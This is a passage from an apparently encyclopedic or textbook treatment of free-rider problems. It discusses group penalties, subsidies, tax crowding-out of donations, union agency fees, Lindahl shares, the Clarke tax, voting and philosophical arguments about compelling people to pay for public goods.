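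On average, 81% of players contributed when the group had committed to the penalty and 43% when it hadn't. Groups that want a penalty may be more cooperative to begin with, but the random choice allows a fairer comparison between groups with the same number of supporters. With two supporters, 76% contributed under the penalty and 43% without it, and with three, 92% and 56%. With only one supporter, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and players earned slightly less under the penalty because the group often missed its target and everyone paid.

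The group penalty also took time to raise earnings. Over all 50 rounds, players who had the option of a group penalty earned no more than players in groups without penalties. In the last ten rounds, they earned about 40 tokens a round compared with 37, and more than 60% of them contributed compared with 34%. When players instead committed in advance to fining any individual who appeared not to have contributed, about half contributed in the last ten rounds, although the difference from the group penalty is less certain. With such unreliable information, fines on individuals punish many contributors and miss many free riders. A group penalty is just as unfair to contributors when it is imposed, but no one incurs it if everyone contributes.

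### Paying contributors instead

An authority can also pay contributors instead of penalizing free riders. In the three-person example, paying more than 10 points to anyone who gives all 20, or more than 0.5 points for each point given, has the same effect on the choice as a fine or charge of that size.

A subsidy costs the authority the most when everyone complies. If it persuades all three players to contribute, the authority pays out more than 30 points every round, which is more than full contribution adds to the group's total. The players receive those points, so they aren't wasted, but someone has to supply them. A fine costs the least when it persuades all three, because the authority never has to collect it.

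*Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) models an institution that can either reward every cooperator or punish every defector. Suppose the institution spends one point for every point it gives or takes away, and each reward or penalty is 20 points. In a population of 300 with 297 cooperators, it would spend 5,940 points on rewards or 60 on punishments. With only three cooperators, the figures are reversed. To keep its spending down, the institution would therefore reward cooperators while fewer than half the population cooperates and punish defectors once more than half does.

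In *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026), the same research group finds that the incentives that maximise welfare differ systematically from those that minimise the institution's spending or maximise cooperation. The researchers measure welfare as everyone's total payoff minus what the institution spends. Spending one point to give someone one point leaves welfare unchanged, apart from the effect on behaviour, while spending one point to take one point away reduces welfare by two. For point-for-point rewards, they prove that welfare rises with the size of the reward up to a single best level and falls beyond it.

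These models fit prison sentences better than fines because they count whatever a defector loses as a loss to society. That is roughly true of a prison sentence, but a fine goes to the treasury, and the government can spend it. The models also leave out where the institution's budget comes from. A government that pays subsidies has to tax somebody, often the same people who receive them.

The economist Josef Falkinger proposed a scheme that taxes people who give less than the average and uses the money to subsidize people who give more. Suppose the rate is 0.6 points for each point of difference between a player's contribution and the average of the other two. If three players give 0, 10 and 20 points, the differences are −15, 0 and +15. The first player pays 9 points, the second pays nothing and the third receives 9. The taxes and subsidies always cancel out, so the authority needs no budget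 and has no revenue left over.

A player who gives one more point loses 0.5 but gains 0.6 through the scheme, so full contribution is the dominant strategy. The rate has to exceed 1 − *a*, the same threshold as for a charge on points withheld. But if everyone free rides, nobody owes anything under this scheme, whereas a charge of 0.6 per point withheld would take 12 points from each player. The scheme assumes that people ought to contribute similar amounts. If some members are much poorer than others, comparing everyone with the same average would make the poor subsidise the rich.

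*A Simple Mechanism for the Efficient Private Provision of Public Goods* (Falkinger, Fehr and colleagues, 2000) tested the scheme in a large series of experiments. The scheme immediately produced large gains in efficiency in many different settings, and the equilibrium predicted people's behaviour rather well. The flat fine did less well in Kamijo's experiment, where many players moved away from contributing over time even though it was also the dominant strategy.

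### Letting the group choose

Members who will live under a penalty could also choose it themselves. Apart from any effect that voting has on their willingness to comply, there is fairly encouraging evidence that they can pick a rule that works. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Putterman, Tyran and Kamei in which people voted on formal penalty systems, and most learned to choose one that helped to solve the free-rider problem. The groups that could buy a hired gun usually did, even though any member could have left the others to pay.

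Players were less keen on the group penalty. Duell and colleagues recorded 1,150 votes, one per group per round. About 46% of individual choices were in favour, and at least three of the four members supported the penalty in only 34% of the votes. Under majority rule, most groups would have gone without it most of the time.

This may have been reasonable. A hired gun cost each member about 67 cents on average and fined only the lowest contributor. The group penalty cost every member 20 tokens if even one person did not comply, and a player who had seen others free ride had good reason to expect that. Players who had contributed more in the past were more likely to vote for the group penalty. The groups with the most to gain from a penalty may therefore be the least likely to adopt one that works only if everyone complies.

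## Paying for the good through compulsory taxes

A compulsory tax removes the choice not to contribute, which a fine leaves open, so people can free ride only by evading the tax. In the three-person example, someone who evades a 20-point tax gains 10 points, the same amount a free rider gained.

Tax evasion is often easier to police than free riding, because the authority can collect the money wherever payment is easiest to enforce. For example, employers can withhold income tax before workers receive their wages. British lighthouses were funded on the same principle. Nobody could stop a passing ship from using the light, but ships had to call at ports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how shipowners paid "light dues" there for each voyage, based on tonnage.

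Taxes suit public goods that cost money to provide, such as an army or a sewer, because they raise that money. A fine raises none if everyone obeys the rule it enforces, but it can work well for goods that depend on people's own conduct, such as clean streets, which people provide by not littering.

### When gifts fall by as much as the tax

Public radio, museums and help for the poor get money from both taxes and donors. If the state pays more, donors may give less, which economists call crowding out. In the extreme case, the tax adds nothing to total funding.

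The linear public goods game can't show people withdrawing their gifts, because a selfish player in it gives nothing. If each extra unit of the good is worth less than the one before, selfish people may give something, though still less than would be best for the group. Suppose two people each have an income of 50 and want their private spending to be twice the amount of the good. Each gives 10 and keeps 40 for private spending, and the two gifts together provide 20 units of the good.

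Now the state taxes each of them 4 and spends the 8 on the same good. If both still gave 10, each would have only 36 left and there would be 28 units of the good, more than either wants at that price. So each cuts their gift to 6. Each then has 40 left again, and the total is still 6 + 6 + 8 = 20.

This result doesn't depend on the tastes assumed in the example. Before the tax, someone who gives *g* while the other gives 10 keeps 50 − *g* and enjoys 10 + *g* units of the good. After the tax, the other person gives 6 and the state gives 8. Someone who now gives *g* − 4 keeps 46 − (*g* − 4) = 50 − *g* and enjoys 14 + (*g* − 4) = 10 + *g*. The tax rules out only the combinations that involved giving less than 4, so the combination that was best before the tax is still the best one available.

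Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, proved that moving income from one giver to another leaves the total given unchanged, even if one of them values the good much more. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, extended this result and used the same model to analyse how far government provision displaces private gifts. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, a laboratory test, found that redistribution left total contributions unchanged, although individuals adjusted their gifts by less than the theory predicts.

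A tax has no effect at all only if everyone who pays it already gives at least as much as the tax takes. The state must spend the money on the same good, and people must care only about their private spending and the total amount of the good, not about who provides it. The tax must also be a fixed sum that people can't reduce by changing what they do.

If the state takes 14 from each person instead of 4, each would have to give −4 to keep the total at 20. Nobody can give less than zero, so they stop giving and the total rises to 28.

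The result also fails if the tax falls on someone who gave nothing. Suppose a third person has an income of 30 and gives nothing, and the state takes 8 from that person alone. If the two givers cut their gifts by 4 each, each would be 4 richer with the same amount of the good as before, and would want to spend some of that gain on the good. So they cut their gifts only to 6.8 each, and the total rises to 21.6.

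That is still a poor return on a tax of 8, and it gets worse as the number of givers grows. With 100 givers of the same kind, the tax would raise the total by only 0.04. So in this model, a government that wants noticeably more of the good has to spend more than people would have given altogether. This is no obstacle for national defence, where there are hardly any gifts to displace, but it could matter a great deal for a charity.

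An income tax that pays for a public good can reduce private gifts to it by less or more than the tax raises. Kondo and Glazer (2016), in *Governmental Provision of Public Goods Need Not Crowd Out Private Provision*, consider goods that take time to enjoy. A tax on wages makes work less rewarding, so people have more time for the good and value it more, and their gifts may fall by less than the tax. Barbieri and Malueg (2014), in *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods*, find that average gifts can also fall by more than the tax. Some people give little in most years and a lot in years when their income is very high, which is when a proportional tax takes the most from them.

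### The value of the act of giving

Andreoni (1990) called the standard model's predictions "very extreme and implausible". He proposed that people also value the act of giving itself, which he called "warm glow", so paying a tax is an imperfect substitute for giving. In the example, someone who responded to the tax of 4 by cutting their gift from 10 to 6 would have the same private spending and the same amount of the good as before, but would lose the warm glow from giving the other 4. People therefore cut their gifts by less than the tax, and total funding for the good rises.

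IZA World of Labor's evidence review *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* describes an experiment that isolated this motive. Participants could divide $10 between themselves and a charity. For every dollar they gave, the experimenters cut another payment to the charity by a dollar, so the charity received the same amount whatever they did. Someone who cared only about that total had no reason to give, yet participants gave about 20% of their money on average.

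The balance between the two motives seems to depend on how much others already give. In *Why Do People Give?*, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014) let participants divide $40 between themselves and a child whose house had been damaged by fire, while a foundation gave the child between $4 and $48. When the foundation gave little and then increased its donation, participants cut their own gifts by the same amount. When it already gave more, they cut their gifts by less than the increase. This makes sense if people care most about the total the child receives when the child has very little. Once the child is well provided for, warm glow may account for more of what people give.

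### How much giving a tax displaces

In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, Andreoni (1993) tested the neutrality result on 108 economics students in groups of three. Each student had seven tokens and a table showing the payoff from every choice. Selfish players would give three tokens each in equilibrium, while the group would do best if everyone gave six. In some sessions, the table already included a tax of two tokens per player, and players chose how much more to give.

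The average contribution, counting the two tokens of tax, rose from 2.78 tokens without the tax to 3.35 with it, whereas complete crowding out would have left it unchanged. Voluntary gifts therefore fell by 1.43 tokens, or 71.5% of the tax. In the last round before players changed groups, they fell by 84% of the tax.

Andreoni also tried a minimum contribution. Eighteen players saw the original range of choices but had to give at least two tokens. They too gave 3.35 tokens on average, so it made no difference to the average whether the experimenter took two tokens or required players to give them.

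Part of the increase came directly from the tax forcing up the lowest contributions. Without a tax, players gave nothing in 9% of choices and one token in 7%. Raising those choices to two tokens would have increased the average by about 0.25, a little under half of the actual rise. But players also became more generous, contributing four or more tokens in 39% of choices with the tax, compared with 26% without it. Andreoni suggests that requiring everyone to give at least two tokens limits how far others can exploit a generous player. If so, a modest compulsory minimum could encourage conditional cooperators to give more than the minimum.

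Later experiments found more crowding out. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann (2004), in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis*, repeated Andreoni's design and found that an imposed tax displaced gifts almost completely. *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods* reports a version with two tax levels and a wider range of choices. It could reject complete crowding out in only one of its three comparisons, the one closest to Andreoni's design.

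The way the tax is described also affects how much it crowds out voluntary gifts. In experiments with real charities that IZA World of Labor reviews, crowding out was small when participants didn't know where the charity's other money came from. It was complete when the experimenters told them that the money came from a tax on their own funds.

Outside the laboratory, most estimates of crowding out are much smaller. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, studies of American public radio found that a dollar of government money reduced private contributions by 12 to 19 cents. Such figures are hard to interpret because a charity with a good reputation may attract both donors and government grants, which hides some of the crowding out.

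Two studies in the IZA review deal with this problem better. One followed 5,000 British charities that applied for National Lottery grants between 2002 and 2005. The incomes of successful and unsuccessful applicants had followed similar trends beforehand. The grants did not displace other income afterwards, and medium-sized charities gained some. The other study compared American states that did and didn't use lottery revenue for education, and found that the revenue reduced education-related donations by 8%. Lottery money isn't a tax, though, and people may react differently to money the state takes from them. Some studies that found larger reductions attributed them to charities doing less fundraising once they had a grant.

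*Government support and charitable donations* (2017) combined the existing estimates. In experiments, donations fell by an average of 64 cents for each extra dollar of government support, while in other studies they rose by 6 cents. The experiments isolate the effect of the tax, but they remove most of the reasons people have for supporting a particular cause. They also make the state's contribution unusually easy to see, whereas few donors to a hospital know what it received from the government last year. In *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking conclude that none of the four theories they reviewed sufficiently explains why the results vary so much. Someone designing a tax should expect to lose some donations, probably more if donors can see that their taxes now pay for the same thing.

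### Why a unit of tax can cost more than a unit

Raising one unit of tax usually costs people more than the one unit assumed in the examples so far, because they change their behavior to pay less tax. Suppose a customer would pay 100 for a job that a plumber would do for 80. With a 30% income tax, the plumber would keep only 70 and so would turn the job down. The customer and plumber would lose a combined gain of 20, and the government would collect nothing.

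Something similar happens when a government raises an existing tax. Suppose people earn 1,000 in total and pay 30%, or 300. When the rate rises to 31%, they work slightly less and earn 995. Revenue rises by only 8.45, to 308.45. The increase costs taxpayers about 10, which is the extra tax on their original earnings. They lose very little from the work they gave up, since it was barely worth doing at the old rate. Each extra unit of revenue therefore costs them about 1.18, before counting the expense of collecting the tax.

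This raises the standard that a public good has to meet. If raising money had no such cost, the good would be worth providing whenever its total benefits exceeded its price, a test that goes back to Samuelson. At 1.18 per unit raised, the benefits have to exceed the price by 18%. In the three-person example, 60 points in the shared account return 90. Raising the 60 points through this tax would cost about 71, so the group would gain about 19 instead of 30. If each point cost more than 1.5 to raise, the group would do better without the good.

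King derives a general version of this correction in *A Pigovian Rule for the Optimum Provision of Public Goods*. He adds two terms to Samuelson's condition, one for how distorting taxes affect people's willingness to pay for the good and one for the distribution of gains and losses.

Crowding out makes tax finance more expensive. If a unit of tax displaces 0.64 units of gifts, taxpayers bear a cost of 1.18, save the 0.64 they no longer give, and get only 0.36 more units of the good. Each extra unit then costs them about 1.5, equal to the whole benefit in the three-person example. If the tax displaces only 0.13 units of gifts, an extra unit costs about 1.2.

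A fixed tax per head would avoid the distortion, because nobody could reduce it by working less, but it would take as much from the poor as from the rich. Fines can cause the same distortion as an income tax. A law that requires everyone to contribute a fifth of their income or pay a fine discourages work just as a 20% income tax does.

### Compulsory union fees

Private organisations can sometimes collect something close to a tax. In the United States, a union that wins the right to bargain for a workplace has to represent everyone in it, including workers who don't join, so a worker who pays nothing gets the same negotiated wage as one who pays full dues.

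Olson thought large unions could survive mainly because membership was compulsory, but he didn't take this as a sign that workers disliked them. After a 1947 law required ballots on whether to make union membership compulsory, workers voted for it by overwhelming majorities, although few of them attended union meetings. Workers would behave this way if they wanted the union but each preferred to leave the effort to others.

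In 1977, the US Supreme Court allowed public-sector unions to charge non-members an "agency fee" for the cost of bargaining, but not for political campaigns. Mark Janus, who worked for the state of Illinois, paid about $45 a month, or 78% of full dues. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), the Court ruled five to four that such fees violate the First Amendment. The majority reasoned that bargaining with a government is speech about public policy, and that preventing free riding does not justify forcing people to pay for speech they may oppose. Janus said he disagreed with the union's positions and was not a free rider. The same objection applies to taxes, which also take money from people who don't want the good being funded.

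The ruling changed the incentives of members as well as fee payers. At Janus's workplace, leaving the union had saved a worker about $13 a month, because the agency fee was still due, but after the ruling it saved the full $57.

Fee payers responded much as Olson would have predicted. Two large unions, the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees and the Service Employees International Union, reported a combined total of more than 200,000 fee payers in 2017. By the end of 2018, that number had fallen by over 90%. If each lost fee payer had paid as much as Janus did, the unions and their local branches would have lost more than $100 million a year.

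Most members stayed in their unions after the ruling, although a purely selfish worker with no other reason to belong would have left. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 34.4% of public employees belonged to a union in 2017 and 32.2% in 2024. The private-sector rate, which the ruling did not affect, fell proportionally more, from 6.5% to 5.9%. The national figures may understate the ruling's effect, because many states had already banned the fees. Some members probably stayed out of loyalty, and others for benefits that unions reserve for members, such as a vote on the contract or cheaper insurance.

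## Deciding how much to provide and who must pay

An authority can compel everyone to contribute without knowing whether the good is worth having. In the linear public goods game, the experimenter announces what every point is worth. A town council doesn't know what a street lamp is worth to the people on the street, so it could make them pay for a useless one.

Suppose a lamp costs 90 and three people live on the street. The lamp is worth 70 to Ann, 40 to Ben and 10 to Cara, meaning that each would pay up to that amount to have it. None of them would buy it alone, since even Ann would lose 20. But all three can use the same light, so the council should add their valuations together. The total is 120, which is 30 more than the cost, so the lamp is worth building. (It remains so if each unit of tax costs taxpayers 1.18, as in the earlier example, because the lamp then costs them about 106.)

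Under Samuelson's condition, an authority should keep adding units of a public good until the sum of everyone's valuations of one more unit equals the cost of that unit. A buyer of a private good such as bread only has to compare the price with their own valuation, because nobody else can eat the same loaf. Suppose a second lamp would be worth half as much to each resident as the first. The valuations would be 35, 20 and 5, which add up to 60, less than the second lamp's cost, so the council should stop at one lamp.

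Samuelson's condition doesn't determine who pays. If the council charges everyone 30, Ann gains 40, Ben gains 10 and Cara loses 20. Economists call such a change a Hicks-Kaldor improvement, because the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. Ann could give Cara 20 and still be 20 better off. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is little consolation to the losers unless someone actually compensates them.

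### Charging people what the good is worth to them

The council could instead charge each resident in proportion to what the lamp is worth to them. Economists call these charges Lindahl shares, after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl.

| | Value of the lamp | Gain with equal shares | Lindahl share | Gain with Lindahl shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 70 | 40 | 52.5 | 17.5 |
| **Ben** | 40 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
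| **Cara** | 10 | −20 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

Everyone now gains. Spiegel points out in *Clarke-Groves mechanisms for optimal provision of public goods* that there would be little left to solve if the council knew the valuations. But the council has to ask residents for them, and each resident's tax depends on the answer. If only Ann lies and claims that the lamp is worth 40 to her, the reported total falls to 90. The council still builds the lamp, and she pays 40 instead of 52.5. If only Ben lies, he can claim 10 and pay 10 instead of 30. If only Cara lies, she can claim 0 and pay nothing. But if all three do this, the reported total is 50, so the council doesn't build the lamp and each of them is worse off than if they had all told the truth.

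Groves and Ledyard (1977), in *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods*, showed that this is a general problem. Lindahl's rules "create incentives for consumers to be untruthful". Although the tax is compulsory, people can still free ride by understating what the good is worth to them, and the usual result is that too little of it is provided.

Samuelson knew about this problem when he published his condition in 1954. Hammond's *The Economist as Social Physician* quotes him as writing that the solution "exists" and that the problem is how to "find" it. Samuelson considered indoctrinating people to report their valuations honestly, but had no workable method to offer. A year later he wrote of the "fatal inability" of any decentralised market or voting mechanism to find the best amount.

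The economist Leif Johansen thought this too pessimistic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 1977 that there is little evidence that people systematically misstate their preferences in elections. That may be true, but a voter's tax bill doesn't usually depend on how they voted, whereas Ann's Lindahl share depends directly on what she tells the council.

### A tax that makes honesty pay

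Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, found a way to remove the incentive to lie. The authority first assigns everyone a share of the cost that doesn't depend on what they later report. Suppose each share is 30. The residents then report what the lamp is worth to them, and the council subtracts each person's share. If they are honest, the net values are +40 for Ann, +10 for Ben and −20 for Cara. These add up to +30, so the council builds the lamp.

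The council then checks whether leaving out any one resident's report would have changed the decision. If so, that resident pays a tax equal to the net loss their report causes the other residents.

Without Ann, the sum would be 10 − 20 = −10, and the council wouldn't build. Her report therefore changes the decision and costs the other two a combined 10, so she pays a tax of 10 as well as her share of 30. Without Ben the sum would be +20, and without Cara +50. The council would build in both cases, so Ben and Cara pay no tax.

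Ann can't reduce her tax by understating her valuation, because the tax depends only on what the others report. If she claims less than 40, the council doesn't build the lamp and she misses out on a gain of 30. Cara could block the lamp by claiming it would cost her more than 50, but then her report would change the decision, and she would pay a tax of 50 to avoid a loss of 20.

Ann's total payment of 40 also shows why this works. It equals the cost of the lamp minus the 50 the lamp is worth to Ben and Cara. In effect, the council offers Ann the lamp for whatever the others' benefits don't cover. She should accept only if the lamp is worth at least that much to her, which is also when the group should build it.

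The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more expensive version, the Groves-Clarke mechanism, in which the authority pays each person the sum of everyone else's reported net values. For Ann that sum is −10, so she would pay 10, while Ben would receive 20 and Cara 50. Counting their own net values, each would end up with 30, which is the whole group's gain from the lamp. None of them would have a reason to mislead the council, because each would want whatever is best for the group. But the council would have to pay out a net 60, twice what the group gains from the lamp. The Clarke tax avoids these payments by subtracting from each one an amount that the recipient's own report can't affect, which leaves the incentives unchanged.

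The Clarke tax gets people to report truthfully how much they value the good, but the cost shares can still be unfair. Cara tells the truth and still loses 20. If the council had assigned the Lindahl shares in advance, everyone would have gained and nobody would have paid a Clarke tax. But to work out those shares, the council would have needed to know already how much each person valued the good.

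### Limits of the Clarke tax

The council has collected 100 for a lamp that costs 90. If it returns the extra 10 in equal parts, each resident gets 3.33, and Cara has a reason to lie. If she claims that the lamp is worth nothing to her, her reported loss rises from 20 to 30. The council still builds the lamp, but Ann's tax rises to 20 and Cara's refund doubles to 6.67. As with the group penalties described earlier, the money has to leave the group. Clarke suggested that the government could estimate the surplus and pay it back before anyone reports, so that no report affects the refund. The refunds would match the surplus on average, but usually not in any single case.

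Groves and Ledyard cite a theorem by the economist Leonid Hurwicz that no rule can always choose the efficient amount, balance the budget exactly and let each person decide what to report without regard to what others report. Their own rule drops the last requirement. Each person requests an increase or decrease in the amount of the good, and the government provides the sum of the requests. Each person pays a fixed share of the cost, plus a charge that rises with the square of the difference between their request and the average of the others' requests. They also get a deduction that is larger when the others' requests vary more.

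With at least three people, these charges and deductions cancel out, and any equilibrium is efficient under fairly general conditions. But each person's best request now depends on what the others request, so people have to find the equilibrium. Groves and Ledyard didn't suggest using their rule directly, but they reported that Vernon Smith had tested a simpler version with a procedure for adjusting requests, and that his experimental groups quickly reached the best amount.

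The surplus matters less in large groups. Clarke calculates that if more than ten people take part and their assigned prices are off by about 10%, the surplus is at most 0.05% of the cost, compared with 11% in the lamp example. Hellwig (2021) also finds that the surplus tends to zero as the number of participants grows.

Collusion is harder to dismiss, because Ben can save Ann her tax of 10 by claiming that the lamp is worth 50 to him instead of 40. This costs him nothing, and she can pay him for the favour. Clarke argued that deals like this wouldn't lead to the wrong amount of the good, and here the council still builds the lamp.

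But other deals do change the decision. Suppose Cara pays Ben 15, and each claims that the lamp would cost them 100. The council doesn't build it, and neither pays a tax, because either claim alone would have blocked it. Ben gets 15 instead of the 10 he would have gained from the lamp, and Cara loses 15 instead of 20. Ann loses the 30 she would have gained. Such deals are probably rare among thousands of strangers, but an industry association or a political party could organise one.

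People can also owe a Clarke tax when the authority builds nothing. Suppose the lamp were worth 35 each to Ann and Ben and 10 to Cara. The total of 80 would be less than the cost, so the council would not build it. With equal shares, Ann and Ben would each gain 5 from the lamp, so without Cara's report the council would have built it. Cara would therefore owe 10, the combined gain that Ann and Ben lose, even though the council made the right decision. In *A Solution to the Public Good Provision Problem*, Fryxell objects to charging people in Cara's position and proposes a version of the tax that satisfies a stricter fairness principle. This version keeps the incentive to be honest, and its budget comes close to balancing in large populations.

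Clarke also assumed that what a good is worth to people doesn't depend on how much money they have left. This is reasonable for a street lamp but not for a health service that costs a tenth of everyone's income. *Strategy-proof allocation mechanisms for economies with public goods* (2013) proves that, without assumptions like this, the only rules under which nobody can gain by lying are dictatorial ones, which always choose what is best for the same person.

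Finally, people have to know what the good is worth to them. Clarke admitted that someone in a large group has little reason to find out, just as a voter has little reason to study a ballot. He expected most people to accept a default charge, while people with unusual tastes would form groups to report on their behalf.

### Putting it to a vote

Governments usually settle these questions by voting, which requires much less of people. If the three split the cost equally, Ann and Ben vote for the lamp and Cara votes against it. The majority makes the right decision, and nobody can gain by voting dishonestly when there are only two options.

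But a vote doesn't measure how much each person gains or loses. If the lamp were worth 25 to Ben instead of 40, its total value would be 105 and it would still be worth building, but Ben and Cara would outvote Ann. If it were worth 35 each to Ann and Ben, they would vote for it even though it would cost more than its total value, because Cara would pay a third of the bill. The Clarke tax would lead to the right decision in both cases.

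With more than two options, there may be no stable winner. Prajapati (2025), in *Decisions of Public Goods Game Through the lens of Game Theory*, gives the standard example, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the 1780s. Three voters choose between low, medium and high spending:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Smith** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Jones** | Medium | High | Low |
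| **Fudd** | High | Low | Medium |

When one majority of voters prefers a low level of provision to a medium one, another prefers medium to high, and a third prefers high to low, the result depends on the order of the votes, so whoever sets the agenda can decide it.

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that such cycles can't occur if every voter has one favourite level of spending and likes other levels less the further they are from it. The median voter's favourite level then wins. Fudd breaks the condition by preferring both extremes to the middle. A parent might feel this way about schools, wanting either excellent public ones or low taxes and a private one.

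That level needn't satisfy Samuelson's condition. Suppose everyone values a good equally and pays for it through a proportional income tax. In most countries the median earner makes less than the average, so the median voter pays less than an equal share of the cost of each extra unit and votes for more of the good than is efficient.

Voting with equal shares is hardest on people like Cara, who place a low value on the good. Grüner, in *Public Goods, Participation Constraints and Democracy*, observes that such people contribute more under majority rule than they would under an efficient scheme with a balanced budget. Cara therefore has more reason to accept an efficient scheme if the alternative is a vote she expects to lose than if she could veto the lamp. Grüner proves that in some cases, but not all, there is an efficient scheme with a balanced budget that leaves nobody worse off in expectation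 than majority voting.

A council that wanted to avoid compulsion could let anyone refuse to take part. Athanasiou and Valletta (2023), in *Binary public decisions with a status quo*, studied rules for a yes-or-no project that allow this and give nobody a reason to lie. They found that unanimity is the only such rule that treats everyone alike and that no other such rule improves on. With equal shares, Cara's veto would then stop the lamp. *The Theory of Incentive Mechanisms and the Samuelson Critique* similarly concludes that Samuelson's pessimism about voluntary solutions is justified if there are many people and the rule can't rely on assumptions about what they believe.

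### Making people pay for what they did not ask for

Whatever method the council uses, it may charge people for a good they never requested. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart offered a justification in 1955, arguing that when people restrict their own liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have "a right to a similar submission" from those who benefit. On this view, if Ann and Ben have paid for the lamp and Cara walks home by its light, she owes them her share. Her use of the light doesn't harm them, but Garrett Cullity objects to free riding as unfair, because the free rider takes a privilege while relying on others not to take it.

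Robert Nozick rejected Hart's principle in 1974. He imagined people who throw books into your house and then demand payment, and neighbours who set up a public address system and expect you to take a turn entertaining everyone. You may well have enjoyed the music, but you never agreed to the arrangement. Nozick thought the unfair party is whoever forces a benefit on somebody and then demands something in return.

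John Rawls at first followed Hart but later limited the obligation to people who voluntarily accept the benefits of a just institution. This limit avoids Nozick's examples, but it excludes much of what governments do, because nobody can decline an army's protection.

Richard Arneson and Cullity replied that Nozick's examples differ from the goods that states typically provide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a village that needs a fence to keep out tigers. The villagers divide the work fairly, and the fence is worth more to each of them than his or her share. The fence necessarily protects everyone, including those who don't agree to help, whereas books can be sold to the people who want them. George Klosko and others have used the same reasoning to defend an obligation to support the state, at least where it provides goods as important as public order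 and security.

Like the fence, the street lamp is a good that nobody can keep Cara from enjoying. Whether it meets the other conditions depends on how the council divides the cost. If Cara's share is 7.5, the lamp is worth more to her than she pays, and refusing to pay looks unfair. If her share is 30, it isn't, and she has much the same complaint as Nozick's reluctant disc jockey. Arneson and Cullity's defence of compulsion therefore depends on the valuations that the council finds hard to discover.

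A. John Simmons also questions whether a state is the kind of cooperative scheme to which a principle of fairness applies. Citizens disagree about which goods the state should provide, and it isn't obvious that all of them gain overall. Some may regard a supposed benefit as a harm. *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, by the economist Murray Rothbard, gives the example of an absolute pacifist who would rather have no police in the area. For such a person, no share of the cost is low enough to meet the first condition in the tiger example.

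### From unfairness to force

Even if Cara acts unfairly by refusing to pay, it doesn't follow that the others may force her. They could build the lamp anyway and think less of her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of Hart's approach must also claim that force becomes reasonable when a good is important enough and a group can't expect to produce it otherwise.

The lamp fails this test in Cara's case, because Ann and Ben don't need her money. It is worth 110 to the two of them together, so Ann could pay 55 and Ben 35, and they would still gain 15 and 5. Each may hold out in the hope that the other will pay more, but that is a reason to compel Ann and Ben, not Cara. An army meets the test much more easily, because no small group of citizens could afford one.

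Coercion is also a harm in itself. If Cara would pay more than 30 to avoid being forced, over and above the money she loses, the harm of forcing her outweighs the lamp's entire net benefit. People may reasonably count the risk that an authority will abuse its powers as a harm too.

Anthony de Jasay, an economist sceptical of the state, questioned how much compulsion achieves. In the Online Library of Liberty's *Anthony de Jasay on the free rider problem (2008)*, he traces free riding to any arrangement that doesn't contractually tie benefits to contributions. He also notes that some contributors would rather pay for a good that free riders will use than go without it. If there are enough of them, they will fund the good without being forced to, as they could with the lamp.

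His diagnosis also applies to taxes, which separate what people pay from what they get. When Ann and Ben vote for a lamp funded in equal shares, Ann and Cara each pay 30, though the lamp is worth 70 to Ann and only 10 to Cara. The tax stops Cara from free riding on Ann and Ben, but it also lets them pass part of their costs on to her.

This is a good argument against assuming that every public good needs a tax. It is weaker for goods that need many contributors, such as sewers, because conditional cooperators may not keep giving long enough to maintain them.

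Other critics object to the use of force even when everyone would gain. Hans-Hermann Hoppe, an Austrian School economist, denies that violence against someone could be justified because a good is useful to them and wouldn't exist without their money. Someone who wants nothing to do with the group can add that its standards of reasonable cooperation don't apply to outsiders. John Stuart Mill's harm principle seems to support these objections, since it allows force against people only to prevent harm to others, and a free rider on a non-rivalrous good may harm nobody. But applied this strictly, the principle would also seem to rule out punishing people for tax evasion, and most people think such punishment is legitimate.

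If the council exempts people who don't want the good, it again has to ask questions that people can gain by answering falsely. It could let Cara off, since Ann and Ben can afford the lamp without her. But if it exempts everyone who claims to have little use for a lamp, Ann and Ben can make the same claim to avoid paying.

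## Charging for the use of a shared resource

The council had to ask Cara what the lamp was worth to her because it couldn't tell from what she did. An authority managing a fishery or a crowded road can instead count how many fish each boat lands or how often each car uses the road, and charge people for what they use. Anyone who doesn't think the resource is worth the price can stay away.

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes what happens when nobody charges herdsmen to use a pasture that is open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps everything it sells for, while the damage from its grazing falls on all of them, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a free-rider problem because each herdsman has an incentive not to do his part in keeping the pasture usable, even though nobody is free riding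 on anyone else's restraint if no herdsman holds back.

Hardin, an ecologist, saw little point in appealing to people's consciences, since those who ignore the appeal profit from those who heed it. He recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by the majority of the people affected. His model was taxation. People grumble about compulsory taxes but accept them, he wrote, because "voluntary taxes would favor the conscienceless". (His pasture has no rules at all to begin with, whereas many real communities govern their commons themselves.)

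He also contrasted bank robbery with parking. Society bans bank robbery because it wants none, but it does want some parking, so cities install meters that charge more the longer a driver stays. Fishing and driving are like parking. The first few boats or cars do a lot of good and little harm, and a ban would lose that benefit. A charge per unit lets people keep the uses that are worth more to them than the charge and give up the rest.

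### Five users and a charge of 48

Suppose five people share a resource, and every unit that anyone uses yields 120 − X, where X is their total use. If person *i* uses xᵢ units, then

gain of *i* = xᵢ × (120 − X).

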